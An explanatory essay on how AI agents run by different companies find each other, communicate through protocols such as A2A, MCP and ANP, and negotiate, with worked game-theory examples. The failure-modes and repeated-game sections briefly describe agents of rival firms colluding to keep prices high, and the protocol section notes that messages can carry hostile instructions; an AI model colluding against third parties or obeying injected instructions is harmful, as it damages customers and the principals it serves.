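# How separate AI systems could cooperate and trade resources, and how that can lead to collusion or cascading failure

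## What it means for separate AI systems to be connected

AI agents are computer systems that carry out tasks for somebody with little supervision, such as searching the web, writing and running code, filling in forms, placing orders and sending messages. Most of them serve one owner and interact only with that owner's files, software and staff. Some companies have begun to let their agents deal with other companies' agents. Once connected, the systems can trade, because one may have data, computing capacity or money that the other's owner lacks. The connection can also let them coordinate at the expense of third parties, or let a fault in one system damage the next. Much of the vocabulary for describing these interactions comes from economics, particularly game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

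### Agents, principals and networks

An agent is a system that runs in a loop, which *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks into steps. A large language model, a program trained to produce text, plans how to make progress on a task. Software around the model turns the plan into an action, such as a database query or a purchase order. The model then receives the outcome as new input, and the cycle repeats. The loop lets the system try another approach when one fails. A program that produces a single answer and stops has no loop, so Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent. They also caution that words like "plan" and "negotiate" describe output that would pass for planning or negotiating if a person had produced it, and do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

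An agent acts on the authority of a principal, the person or organisation accountable for what the agent does. The other party to a dealing, whether agent or principal, is the counterparty. A network is a group of agents that one owner runs, and two networks are separate when they have different owners.

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another. Messages are links, but so is a calendar or file that two agents both edit, so agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. Links cause problems even within a single company. Gradient Institute's *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which covers systems under one owner, warns that individually safe agents may not be safe as a group, because some failures arise only from their interaction.

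### What changes when there are two owners

For example, a logistics company might use a network to plan lorry routes and leave its servers idle for part of the night. A weather company's network produces detailed forecasts for roads and ports, which the logistics company wants. The weather company wants time on the idle servers because its network could produce better forecasts with more computing time than the company owns.

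If one firm owned both networks, a manager would give the spare hours to the forecasting agents and the forecasts to the routing agents. With two owners, both companies gain from the exchange, but each gains more if it gives less and gets more. Reid and colleagues call such a situation mixed-motive, meaning that the parties both want the task to succeed but disagree over who gets the value.

Separate owners do not always have opposed interests, though. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) sorts its test scenarios by how far the agents' incentives agree. Legal specialists who hold different documents but compile one set of deliverables are at the cooperative end, software engineering and security are in the middle, and commerce and contract negotiation are at the competitive end. In all of these scenarios, credentials, legal privilege or the layout of the network keep some information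 private, in addition to any instructions given to the agents. Two networks can keep information from each other without having rival aims, or the reverse.

Hidden workings cause problems even between companies on friendly terms. The logistics company cannot inspect the models, instructions or current state of the weather company's agents, and each company's logs cover only its own systems. When a forecast arrives late, the logistics company has a record of sending the request and the weather company has a record of what happened to it, but neither has both. Neither company can test the combined system alone, either. Reid and colleagues suggest testing against plausible stand-ins for the other company's agents, but they concede that the result depends heavily on guesses about how the real agents are built.

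When something goes wrong between two agents in the same firm, someone there has the authority to stop both, reverse a transfer and settle the dispute. Nobody has that authority over agents from different firms unless the firms have agreed on someone. A firm that has shared data with another can get it back only if the other firm cooperates or a court intervenes, and both happen at human speed, while the agents act faster. *Relic* (2026), a work on long-lived organisations made up of agents, lists questions that exchanging messages does not settle: who owns a task, what evidence shows that a party has met an obligation, who may revise a commitment, and how a dispute ends.

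### Three tiers of shared rules

Companies can supply some of what is missing by agreeing on rules. Reid and colleagues, in a report Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sort deployments into tiers by how much common governance binds the two agents in the system that share the least.

Singular governance is the tier in which one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Telstra, the Australian telecoms company, has tested agents of this sort that detect an outage in its network and move critical applications to healthy hardware. The risks in this tier come from the agents' interactions with each other.

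Federated governance covers several organisations that deploy agents under an agreed framework. The contractual part of the framework settles matters such as liability and disputes, and the technical part provides things like message formats and a shared way to check identities. The participants may write the rules together, or a marketplace may set them for everyone who joins. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both work within an international framework. Their example with agents is a buyer's procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. So far only the buyer's side has been automated, as with the firm Pactum's agents, which negotiate with human suppliers for Walmart.

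An open environment has no common framework. An agent built on OpenClaw, a free agent framework released in January 2026, can check its user in for a flight or work through a company's customer-service system on the open web, but it has no register of acceptable counterparties to consult. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every counterparty in this tier as a possible adversary. A company can either keep its agent's powers very narrow or adopt voluntary standards for identity and reputation, though the infrastructure behind those standards is largely immature.

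The logistics and weather companies would be in the federated tier if they signed a contract or met on a marketplace with binding terms. If their agents simply came across each other online, the companies would be in the open tier. The companies choose the tier, and the choice does not depend on how capable their agents are. But a company can change tier without noticing. For example, a service desk designed for human customers leaves singular governance as soon as a customer sends an agent to contact it.

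### What was in use in 2026

Despite this infrastructure, Reid and colleagues found that in mid-2026 many organisations had several agents but few had deliberately connected them. The agents that did interact were mostly coding tools that started helper agents for parts of a job, and assistants that encountered each other through shared documents and calendars.

Agents that dealt with outsiders worked within tight limits. They turned submitted documents into structured data or answered customers' questions from a handbook. When such a system had several parts, one part typically handed the whole case to the next, with no back-and-forth, and often only one agent was active at a time. Reid and colleagues could not yet say which uses of highly autonomous agents would be viable in dealings with outsiders. Most of the start-ups they knew of were also selling tightly limited agents.

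These findings come from conversations with people at selected marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. They are good evidence of what careful companies were doing but weak evidence of how common any practice was, and they leave out most of what consumers do. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) draws on records from Moltbook, a social platform for agents, where 174,458 agent accounts posted or commented between January and March 2026. Account names don't show how many people run the accounts, so the figure measures activity more than the number of independent agents.

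In *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment in December 2025, the AI developer Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for them. Exame's *Duas IAs podem fechar um acordo sozinhas?* (2026) reports that agents for 69 employees closed 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total, and that no human intervened in the bargaining. The agents acted for different people, but a single company ran all of them, so they were one network by the definition above.

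A trial in Japan more closely resembles the example of the logistics and weather companies. Fujitsu (2025) announced that in January 2026 it would begin field trials of technology that lets agents from different companies in a supply chain work together, starting with Rohto Pharmaceutical's supply chain. One agent sends proposals to the others and collects their responses to look for a plan that suits the whole chain, while each company keeps its confidential data to itself. The trials run until March 2027, according to Infobae's *Fujitsu desarrolla una tecnología de colaboración entre múltiples agentes de IA* (2025). Fujitsu's advertised savings of up to 30 per cent of transport costs come from earlier tests on virtual supply chains.

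The clearest case of trade between separate networks is GigaNetwork, a platform run by the Russian bank Sberbank, where companies' agents look for counterparties, negotiate terms and see a deal through to settlement. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaNetwork* (2026) described the launch in June and the first pilots, including a purchase of electrical components by the fertiliser producer PhosAgro. On 27 November, TASS's *AI agents of Russia, India made cross-border deal on Sber platform* reported a larger purchase of 100 metric tons of a chemical reagent, for about $323,000, from the Indian supplier Pharcos. This deal was an example of federated governance. The two sides used agents from different developers, the platform verified whom each agent represented, and the payment system enforced spending limits and a list of approved counterparties. People watched the whole process and then approved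 the deal, according to АиФ's *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*.

Payment companies are building similar limits. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within bounds its company had set in advance. Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (September 2026), however, calls agents that complete transactions impractical for now, because people do not trust them with money or binding prices.

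Neither Cognizant nor Sberbank is a neutral source, since Cognizant was presenting its own remedy and Sberbank was promoting its own platform, but their accounts are compatible. Agents with different owners can make a real purchase when a platform checks identities, caps spending and leaves approval to a person. There is much less evidence that companies let them do so without those controls.

### How dealings fail, and a way to write them down

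Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, published in February 2025, names three ways in which dealings between agents go wrong:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate even though the parties share a goal, as when the weather company's agents send forecasts for the wrong ports.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, as when each company holds out for better terms and no exchange takes place.
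- Collusion is cooperation that is itself unwelcome, as when two weather companies' agents keep the price of forecasts high together.

The foundation said at the time that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

Game theory makes the difference between these cases precise. A payoff is a number for what a party gains or loses from an outcome. Suppose the weather company gains 3 units from a night's computing time, and the logistics company loses 1 unit by providing it, through electricity costs and delayed jobs. Suppose also the logistics company gains 3 units from a set of forecasts, and the weather company loses 1 unit by providing them, through lost sales. Each company must decide whether to deliver before it knows what the other has done. In every cell below, the logistics company's payoff comes first.

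| | Weather company delivers | Weather company withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Logistics company delivers** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Logistics company withholds** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the weather company delivers, the logistics company gets 3 by withholding and 2 by delivering. If the weather company withholds, the logistics company gets 0 by withholding and loses 1 by delivering. The logistics company does better by withholding in both cases, and so does the weather company, which has the same payoffs. So both withhold and get nothing, although each could have had 2 if both had delivered.

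That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both companies would be better off if both delivered, but that is not an equilibrium, because either company could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by withholding. Economists call this pattern the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are the companies' own, and they do not determine what an agent will do. A language model may interpret its instructions in a way its principal never intended, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk even inside a single firm.

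The calculation changes if the companies expect to meet again. In a repeated game, the parties play the same game round after round, and each can base its choice on what happened before. Suppose that after each night there is a probability p of another night's exchange, and that each company delivers until the other withholds, then withholds for good. A company that keeps delivering can expect 2 + 2p + 2p² + … = 2/(1 − p). A company that withholds tonight gets 3 and nothing afterwards. Delivering is at least as good when 2/(1 − p) ≥ 3, which means p is at least one third.

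So a fairly modest chance of future business can sustain the exchange if each company can tell whether the other delivered and can recognise it the next time. The two must also not both know in advance which night will be their last. If they did, neither would have a reason to deliver on that night, which would remove the reason to deliver the night before, and so on back to the start. Even when all these conditions hold, permanent withholding is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. The arithmetic is the same whether or not the cooperation benefits anyone else, so the threat of losing future gains can also hold two sellers to a high price at their customers' expense.

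## What a communication protocol settles and what it leaves open

The logistics and weather companies can't exchange anything until one company's agent can send the other's a request it can process. A communication protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules about which message may follow which. For example, a protocol might require each request to carry a number and each reply to repeat it, so the sender can match replies to requests even when the replies come from unfamiliar software.

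Without a common protocol, companies would have to build a separate connection for every partner. Linking n companies this way takes up to n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten companies and 4,950 for a hundred. With a common protocol, each company does the work once. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) traces the demand for a standard to engineers in supply chains and finance, who had to repeat the same integration work for every new supplier.

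### Four things a protocol can fix

A protocol for agents can cover four separate matters, and most protocols treat some of them more fully than others.

- **Discovery** is how an agent finds another agent and learns enough about it to deal with it. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a working draft for an internet standard, separates static discovery, which happens before a task begins (for instance by reading a settings file), from dynamic discovery, in which the agent searches when a need comes up during the task.
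- **Identity** is how an agent proves which principal or network it belongs to.
- **Message form** is the layout of requests, replies and errors, including which fields are compulsory.
- **Task stages** are the steps that a piece of work can pass through, such as accepted, under way and finished, and the moves that each party may make at each step.

### One request through Agent2Agent

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, addresses all four. It defines a message, a task, an artifact (whatever the task produces) and a card that describes an agent. The details below describe version 1.0 and come from Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026).

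Suppose the logistics company's routing agent needs tomorrow's ice forecasts for forty stretches of road. It first fetches the weather company's agent card, a file at a fixed path on that company's web domain. The card gives the weather agent's name and provider, its skills with some sample requests, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the credentials a caller needs. It also lists, in order of preference, the addresses and technical formats callers can use to reach the agent. The routing agent uses the first format it supports.

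This works only if the logistics company already knows the weather company's domain. A company looking for an unfamiliar supplier needs a catalogue. A mid-2025 version of A2A's *Agent Discovery* page mentions catalogues but states that the protocol defines no standard way to query one. Work on registries was still on the project's roadmap in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

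Once the routing agent has the card, it sends a message made of one or more parts, each of which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. The request might combine a sentence with a table of road coordinates. The agent also sends a version number with the message. If the weather company's server supports only version 1.0 and the routing agent uses the older version 0.3, the server returns an error with a specific name, so the developers know what to fix.

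The server can answer a simple question with a single message. For the ice forecasts, it opens a task, assigns an identifier and reports the state as "submitted" and then "working". If the forecasting agent needs more information, such as when the lorries leave, it can change the state to "input required" and wait for another message with the same task identifier. It can use a similar state when credentials are missing.

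The routing agent can check on the task at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the server an address for notifications. By default, the call that sends the message does not return until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare suspects this default is the cause when developers complain that long jobs time out.

When the forecasts are ready, the server sends them as an artifact and marks the task "completed". A task can also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A finished task cannot reopen, and any further message to it produces an error, so a request to correct the forecasts has to start a new task.

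The task identifier also helps staff investigate a late forecast. If both companies log it and agree to share their logs, staff can match the two records. A2A treats the other company's agent as opaque, so the routing agent sees the card, the messages, the states and the artifact, but not the tools, memory or plans behind them. If a task has been "working" for six hours, the other agent might be running a heavy computation or its program might have crashed, and the routing agent can't tell which from the state.

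### Connecting to tools, and to strangers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) says it focuses on what an agent can do rather than on how agents should interact. An MCP server publishes a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it accepts. The agent calls a tool by name, supplies the inputs and gets a result. The weather company's forecasting agent might use MCP to query a database of road temperatures while working on a task it received through A2A.

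MCP can also connect systems at different companies. The weather company could offer its forecasts as an MCP tool, and the logistics company's agent would call a function with fixed inputs. This is simpler than A2A and suits a standard product, but it works less well when the other side has to interpret the request, ask questions or decide whether to take the job.

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026 and removes the opening handshake and the session that earlier versions required. According to the release notes of the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, each request now carries a version number and the sender's details, so any of a company's servers can answer it. If a tool needs a confirmation partway through, the server returns a result marked "input required" and the agent repeats the call with the answer attached. Support for long-running tasks is an optional extension.

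IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was closer to A2A. IBM launched it in March 2025, a month before A2A appeared. BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)* repository describes a manifest that lists an agent's abilities, a "run" for each execution and an "await" step in which the agent pauses for information. These correspond roughly to A2A's card, task and "input required" state. In August 2025, Blair and Segal announced in *ACP Joins Forces with A2A* that ACP was merging into A2A and that its team would wind down separate development. Other protocols also use the initials ACP.

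The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is meant for agents whose owners have no account system in common. Its identity layer uses decentralised identifiers, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for names that organisations can create without a central registrar. Chang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper*, explain how one agent verifies another:

1. The weather company creates an identifier and a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key in a document linked to the identifier.
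2. Its agent signs its first request to the logistics company with the private key and includes the identifier.
3. The logistics company's server looks up the document and uses the public key to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the server returns a token, which the agent attaches to later requests in place of a signature.

Chang and colleagues compare the arrangement to email, where each provider manages its own accounts but messages pass between providers. The identifier documents sit on ordinary web servers, so "decentralised" means that no single body controls all the names. The weather company still has to keep its server and private key secure. The signature proves that the sender holds the key for an identifier, but not that the identifier belongs to a competent weather company or that anyone there approved the request.

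| | MCP | A2A | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery** | The agent lists a server's tools once it knows the server's address | A card at a fixed path on a web domain | A readable name, an identifier or a known address leads to a description of the agent |
| **Identity** | Access tokens from an authorisation server | The card lists the credentials required, and the provider can sign the card | Decentralised identifiers and signatures |
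| **Message form** | A call that names a tool and its inputs | Messages made of text, bytes, links or structured data | The agent's description gives the formats, or the two agents negotiate them |
| **Task stages** | An optional extension | States from "submitted" to one of four endings | Left to the application protocol in use |

The entries for ANP describe its current form, in which negotiating formats is optional, as *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) notes. Reid and colleagues still list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure, even though A2A and ANP both have mechanisms for identifying agents. A mechanism becomes a standard only when most counterparties accept it, and a signature scheme is of little use to a company whose partners do not check signatures.

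### Who controls the protocols, and who uses them

MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, according to the blog post *MCP vs A2A in 2026* (2026). A2A joined on 17 August 2026. The foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). Shared governance matters to competing companies because none of them wants a rival to be able to change the protocol alone. The practical aim, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), is to let businesses mix agents from different providers without building each connection themselves.

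The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project counts close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million. These figures don't measure how many agents use MCP, because a single developer's automated system can download the same kit many times a day. They also don't distinguish connections inside a company from connections between companies.

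More than 150 organisations supported A2A in both April and August 2026. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* gives the same figure for July 2025, which would mean that the published count barely changed for a year. Backing a standard also takes little effort. Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud platforms support A2A, which is better evidence that companies can use it easily, though not that they use it with each other.

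The most concrete cross-company case in the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement involves phones. Huawei uses A2A between its assistant Celia and agents inside apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers so that users can ask them to send messages or start calls. The agents have different owners, and some of the tasks Celia hands to an app's agent run for a long time, but in the WeChat case the user asks for each message or call. The foundation also reports production use in supply chains and financial services but doesn't name the companies.

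### Older protocols and the meaning of a message

Researchers worked on the same problem long before language models. R. G. Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) described how computers could divide work without a central controller. A computer with a job to hand out acts as its manager, and the others are potential contractors.

1. The manager broadcasts an announcement that describes the task, the requirements a contractor must meet, the information a bid must contain and the time when bidding closes.
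2. Each available computer compares the announcements it has received and bids on the one that suits it best.
3. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract to one or more bidders.
4. The contractor does the work. It can split off parts and announce them in turn, which makes it the manager for those parts.
5. The contractor sends reports, ending with a final one that contains the result. The manager can also cancel the contract early.

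A2A has no built-in announcement or bid, though developers could send both as ordinary A2A messages. The routing agent chooses an agent based on its card and sends it the work. Smith's computers were also parts of one system working on one problem, so a manager had no reason to suspect that a bid was misleading, but the weather company's agent may bid to increase its own company's profit.

In the 1990s, researchers tried to standardise what messages do as well as how they look. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from 1993, labelled every message with a performative, a word for the act the message performs. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives "ask-if", "tell" and "reply" as examples. Other fields held the content and identified its language, the receiver and the ontology, a shared vocabulary that defined the terms used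 in the content. But KQML did not formally define the performatives themselves.

In 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) defined each kind of message in its communication language by the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agents involved. For example, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the statement and does not think the receiver already knows whether it is true. The purpose of the message is to make the receiver believe the statement too.

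Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside an agent can check its beliefs. If the weather company's agent informs the logistics company that a road will be clear, the logistics company cannot find out whether the agent believed it, and so cannot tell whether the agent followed the standard. A standard that cannot be checked this way is little help between companies that do not trust each other. In *A social semantics for agent communication languages* (2000), Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. On this view, an "inform" message makes the sender answerable for the statement, whatever the sender believes, and anyone with a record of the messages can work out who is committed to what.

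The objection applies more strongly to language models. In the 1990s, a designer could at least give an agent an explicit list of beliefs and inspect it. The owner of a language model cannot reliably do this, and it is unclear how well "belief" describes what happens inside the model. Singh's alternative requires only the messages and some agreement about what each kind of message commits the sender to.

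FIPA's language found users mainly in academic and defence projects. Ehtesham and colleagues attribute this limited uptake to the work of maintaining ontologies and to the language's wordy format. Unlike FIPA's language, MCP and A2A have no formal definitions of meaning and rely on a language model to interpret descriptions in ordinary words, as *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) explains. This made the protocols much easier to adopt, but the meaning of a description now depends on the model that reads it.

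### Agents that agree on their own protocol

The designers of MCP and A2A fix the message formats in advance. Agora, which Marro and colleagues introduced in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (2024), lets the agents work out the formats themselves. It responds to what they call the agent communication trilemma. They argue that no single format can be the best in versatility (carrying many kinds of message), efficiency (needing little computation per message) and portability (needing little programming effort to support). Natural language is versatile and portable, but a language model has to process every message. A fixed format takes little computation to process, but somebody has to write code for it, and it covers only the cases its designers foresaw.

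Agora agents switch between natural language and agreed formats. The first time the routing agent wants ice forecasts, it asks the forecasting agent in natural language. If it expects to ask often, the two agents negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the format for that kind of request. Each agent can then write a short program that follows the document and handles later requests without a language model. If a request doesn't fit the format, the agents can return to natural language and negotiate again.

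Negotiating a protocol lowers the total cost only if the agents use it often enough. Let a natural-language exchange cost c, a structured exchange cost s, and the negotiation itself cost k. The negotiated protocol is cheaper over n exchanges when k + ns < nc, which means n > k/(c − s). If negotiating costs as much as 20 natural-language exchanges and a structured exchange costs a tenth of a natural-language one, the protocol is cheaper overall from the 23rd exchange. Negotiating is therefore worthwhile for a forecast every night but not for a single purchase.

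In a demonstration with 100 agents, Marro and colleagues report costs five times lower than with natural language alone. Natural language is the most expensive alternative, so two companies that already used A2A with structured data would probably save less. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) puts A2A in the middle of the trilemma, because it offers several ready-made formats and avoids the delay of negotiating one.

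ANP includes an optional version of the same idea, and also has the two agents exchange test data before they rely on their new code. This can catch mistakes that arise because each agent writes its program from its own reading of the agreed text. If one program reads temperatures as Celsius and the other sends Fahrenheit, a sample forecast of 28 degrees for an icy road will probably expose the mistake. The test can miss a misreading that affects only unusual cases.

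### Valid messages with different meanings

Suppose the routing agent sends a request with a field called "deadline" set to 18:00 Greenwich time. The logistics company means that it must have the forecasts by then, when its planners start work. The forecasting agent takes 18:00 as the latest time to start the calculation, which is how the weather company uses the word, and the results arrive at 21:00. Every message fits the format, and the task ends as "completed". The server returns an error when the two agents use different versions of A2A, but there is no error for different meanings of "deadline".

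"Authorised" is harder still, because it can refer to permission to connect, to use a resource, to spend money or to bind the company to a contract, and a credential that proves the first does not prove the others. Suppose the weather company's agent asks for eight hours on the idle servers and states that the request is authorised. The logistics company's system may check only that the agent has valid credentials, while the weather company's staff may have meant only that the agent could ask for a price. Both systems would then record an authorised request, even though nobody had approved the expense.

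In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 18 agent protocols. They distinguish three layers: a communication layer that delivers messages, a syntactic layer that gives them a common structure, and a semantic layer that aligns their meaning. They found that most of the protocols do well on delivery and structure but leave meaning, their weak point, to the developers of each application. In their example, a human travel agent told to "Book a flight to Springfield" would ask which Springfield the customer means, but most protocols have no built-in step for that question.

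In their comparison, they credit A2A with explicit support for clarification, but elsewhere they write that neither MCP nor A2A specifies how agents should negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. These claims can both be true. A2A's "input required" state lets the forecasting agent ask what "deadline" means, but the agent has to recognise that the word is unclear, and in the example above it had no reason to. In its announcement, the Linux Foundation credits A2A with "a common semantic model", but it also quotes Luca Muscariello of Cisco, who calls A2A "the syntactic layer" and looks forward to "richer semantics". Muscariello's description fits the protocol better.

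Companies can remove some of the ambiguity by defining more fields. The logistics company could replace "deadline" with "latest time of receipt", require a time zone and state whether a late forecast still has any value. Yuan and colleagues recommend that a task specification include units, the conditions that must hold before and after each step, and the evidence that shows success. A marketplace could require everyone who joins to use such definitions, which is an advantage of federated governance over an open environment. But someone has to write and maintain the definitions, and that work held back the ontologies of the 1990s. Language models reduce the work because they can often guess correctly what an undefined word means, but they can also guess wrong without any sign that they guessed.

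These misunderstandings also occur inside a single company, but there a manager can decide what "deadline" means for everybody. With two owners, no manager can do this, and one side may benefit from the confusion. The customer and the travel agent both want the flight to go to the right Springfield, but if a vague deadline lets the weather company deliver late at full price, it has little reason to ask for a clearer one.

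### Promises inside a protocol

Agents can exchange promises through any of these protocols, but the protocol itself can enforce only a few. If the weather company's card does not offer notifications, for example, A2A requires its server to refuse a request for them with a specific error, which a caller can test in seconds. The protocol cannot enforce the card's claims about skill. An agent that advertises accurate ice forecasts may produce poor ones, and a signature on the card shows who made the claim but not whether it is true. A status of "completed" is only the weather company's report on its own work, and a correctly formatted message can carry false data or a hostile instruction.

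A protocol also doesn't change the payoffs. In a single exchange, each company still does better by withholding, and sending a promise to deliver takes almost no effort. Payment extensions, such as the Agent Payments Protocol, address one part of this problem.

A protocol does help with two conditions for repeated cooperation. Each company has to recognise the other next time and be able to tell whether the other delivered. Stable identifiers and signatures let companies recognise each other, as long as one that has cheated cannot return under a new identifier. Task records only partly show whether a company delivered. The logistics company can confirm the same evening that a file arrived, covers all forty stretches of road and has the right columns, but it cannot check whether the file was right about the ice until the next day.

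## How agents with different interests negotiate

A protocol can carry the weather company's request for a night of computing time, but the two companies still have to agree on a price. In a negotiation, parties who would both gain from a deal but prefer different deals exchange offers until they accept one or give up. Coordination is easier, because the parties want the same result and only have to make matching choices. If the companies need a common time zone for their records, either zone will do, and neither company gains by hiding which one it prefers. When they negotiate a price, however, the weather company can gain by hiding the most it would pay, and the seller by hiding the least it would accept.

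### The range of possible deals

Suppose the logistics company will accept no less than $40 for the night, which just covers its costs. The weather company will pay no more than $100, which is what the better forecasts would earn it. Each limit is that company's reservation price, the price at which it does equally well with or without the deal.

Any price between $40 and $100 leaves both companies better off. At a price of P dollars, the seller gains P − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − P. The gains always add up to $60, so every extra dollar for one company is a dollar less for the other.

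The limits depend on what else each company could do. If the weather company can rent equivalent time elsewhere for $60, it has no reason to pay more than that here, and the range shrinks to between $40 and $60. If the forecasts would earn it only $30, no price would benefit both companies, so they should not make a deal.

The companies can sometimes increase their total gain by negotiating over more than the price. Suppose that starting at midnight instead of ten o'clock saves the logistics company $20 in delayed jobs and costs the weather company only $5 in late forecasts. The lowest price the logistics company will accept falls to $20, and the highest price the weather company will pay falls to $95, so they now have $75 to share. Researchers call a negotiation over price alone distributive. They call it integrative when the parties can create value by trading concessions.

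### How the parties might split the gain

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash asked which deal between two parties would satisfy four reasonable conditions. No other deal should make both parties better off. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Changing the units in which each party measures its gain should not change the deal, and neither should removing deals the parties would not have chosen anyway. Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two gains.

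In the example, the product is (P − 40)(100 − P). It is 800 at a price of $80 and reaches its maximum of 900 at $70, where each company gains $30. If the weather company has the $60 alternative, the same rule gives a price of $50. A good alternative therefore gets a company a better price even if the company never uses it.

Nash's rule picks an outcome without describing the offers that lead to it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled those offers in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two parties take turns proposing a split, and each refusal delays the deal by one round. Each round of delay multiplies the present value of a gain by δ, which is between 0 and 1. A more patient party has a higher δ.

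Suppose both parties are equally patient, and let x be the proposer's share of the gain. The other party could refuse the offer, propose in the next round and get x then, which is worth δx now. The proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 per cent of the $60, so the price is $71.58 if the seller proposes first and $68.42 if the buyer does. Agents that exchange offers within seconds lose almost nothing by waiting another round, so their δ is close to 1 and the price is close to Nash's $70 whoever proposes first.

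Unequal patience matters much more. If the seller makes the first offer and has a δ of 0.9, while the buyer has a δ of 0.8, the seller's share is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 71 per cent, and the price rises to nearly $83. A weather company that needs the servers before a storm arrives is like the less patient buyer, even if its agent can exchange offers quickly.

In Rubinstein's model, the party that receives the first offer accepts it. Each side knows the other's limit and patience, so neither could learn anything from a refusal. Real negotiations drag on and sometimes fail even when a deal would benefit both sides, in large part because the parties have private information.

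### Why private information blocks good deals

Suppose the logistics company can make one final offer. It does not know the weather company's limit and thinks any figure from $0 to $100 is equally likely. The chance that the buyer accepts a price P is (100 − P)/100, so the seller's expected gain is (P − 40)(100 − P)/100, which is highest at $70. A buyer with a limit of $60 would refuse that offer, although any price between $40 and $60 would have helped both companies. Asking $70 is still the seller's best choice, because a lower price would lose more from buyers who would have paid $70 than it would gain from the others.

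A cleverer procedure can reduce this loss but not remove it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983). They assumed that each party knows only its own limit, that one limit gives no clue to the other, and that the possible limits overlap, so that nobody knows beforehand whether a deal is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no procedure can do all of the following:

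- complete every worthwhile deal;
- make honesty each party's best policy;
- leave neither party expecting to lose by taking part;
- run without money from outside.

If both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere from $0 to $100, the best procedure completes a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. This excludes seven in sixteen of the worthwhile deals, but they are the least valuable ones, so about 16 per cent of the total gain is lost. The companies in the example would get their deal because their gap is $60, but two companies with a gap of $20 would not.

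The theorem also applies to more intelligent agents, because it depends on what the parties know and want, not on how well they reason. It does not apply when the seller's possible limits do not overlap with the buyer's. If everyone knows that a night never costs the seller more than $60 and is never worth less than $80 to the buyer, a fixed price of $70 always benefits both.

### Could agents prove their limits to each other?

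One reply is that AI agents could make the information less private. A program could inspect the logistics company's electricity bills and job queue, confirm that a night costs at least $40, and reveal nothing else. Human negotiators can rarely prove a single fact this way, because they usually have to show their full accounts.

If sellers can easily prove their costs, they have a reason to do so. A seller wants buyers to think its costs are high, so the sellers with the highest costs prove them. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has lower costs, which gives the sellers with the next-highest costs a reason to prove theirs, and so on until only those with the lowest costs stay silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the seller could have supplied the proof.

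Proof can hurt the party that gives it, though. If the logistics company proves that its limit is exactly $40 and the weather company can make a final offer, the offer will be barely above $40. The logistics company would want both sides to disclose at the same time, or to agree on a split first. A neutral program could take both limits, check whether a deal is possible and set the price halfway between them, but this helps only if the program can verify the limits. If the companies type in their own figures, the theorem still applies, because each gains by misstating its limit in its own favor.

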